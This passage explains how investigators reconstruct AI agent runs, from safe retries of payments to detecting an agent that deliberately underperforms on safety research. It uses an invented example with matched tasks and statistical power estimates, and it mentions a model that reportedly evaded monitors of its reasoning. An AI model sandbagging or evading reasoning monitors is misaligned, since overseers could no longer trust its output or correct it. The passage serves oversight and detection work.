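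Sometimes the log does not show what happened. An agent may send a payment and crash before recording the result, so replaying the step could pay twice. Jarmak describes a common precaution in which the system gives each operation an identifier before sending it and reuses that identifier for any retry, so that the outside service can detect the repeat. This makes retries safer, but it does not let anyone test what would have happened without the payment.

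In such cases, an investigator can still compare the run with similar ones in which an agent acted differently, or ask what the agent knew and which rules it broke. These methods give weaker evidence about causes than a rerun does. They are often enough to assign responsibility, which depends on more than what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but they are less adequate for choosing between two repairs.

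### When the agent's average is already low

Prefix values compare an agent with its own usual performance, which is a weakness if the agent works below its ability from the start. In an invented example, an agent deliberately does poor work on safety research, and a tester gives it matched coding tasks presented as either safety research or ordinary product development. The agent completes 20% of the graded items in the safety version and 30% in the product version.

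Suppose the value of a position is the share of graded items the agent can be expected to complete from there. In the safety version, that value is 20% before the first step, so the drops along a run that completes nothing add up to 20 points. The agent also scores 10 points lower here than in its other results, but that gap doesn't appear as a drop at any step because it is there before the run begins.

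The curve doesn't drop at an error the agent always makes, such as abandoning a working solution. Restarting doesn't reveal the error either, because the new attempt has the same low average.

To expose the loss, we need a standard from outside the agent's behaviour on that kind of task. The other version of the tasks provides one, as long as the two versions are equally hard. The tester can check this by giving both versions to a second agent. If it does equally well on each, difficulty is unlikely to explain the first agent's gap. The second agent could also take over from saved points in the first agent's runs. If it regularly completed far more from those points than the first agent did, we would know that more was achievable and roughly where the first agent fell short. The second agent has to be about as capable as the first, because a weaker one might fail for its own reasons and hide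 the gap.

If a strong player loses on purpose to lower their rating, their average soon looks like a weak player's, but a chess engine still marks each bad move because it compares the move with best play. However, the engine can't distinguish a deliberate mistake from an honest one. Similarly, the matched tasks show that the agent did less under one description of the work, but not why. The agent's written reasoning may not reveal the reason either. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model could evade monitors of its reasoning, although this evidence comes largely from tests in which the company instructed it to do so.

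The comparison also needs about 290 graded items in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. No one could detect such a gap by reading a single run, however carefully, so an overseer who suspects this kind of underperformance has to plan the comparison and run both versions of the tasks.
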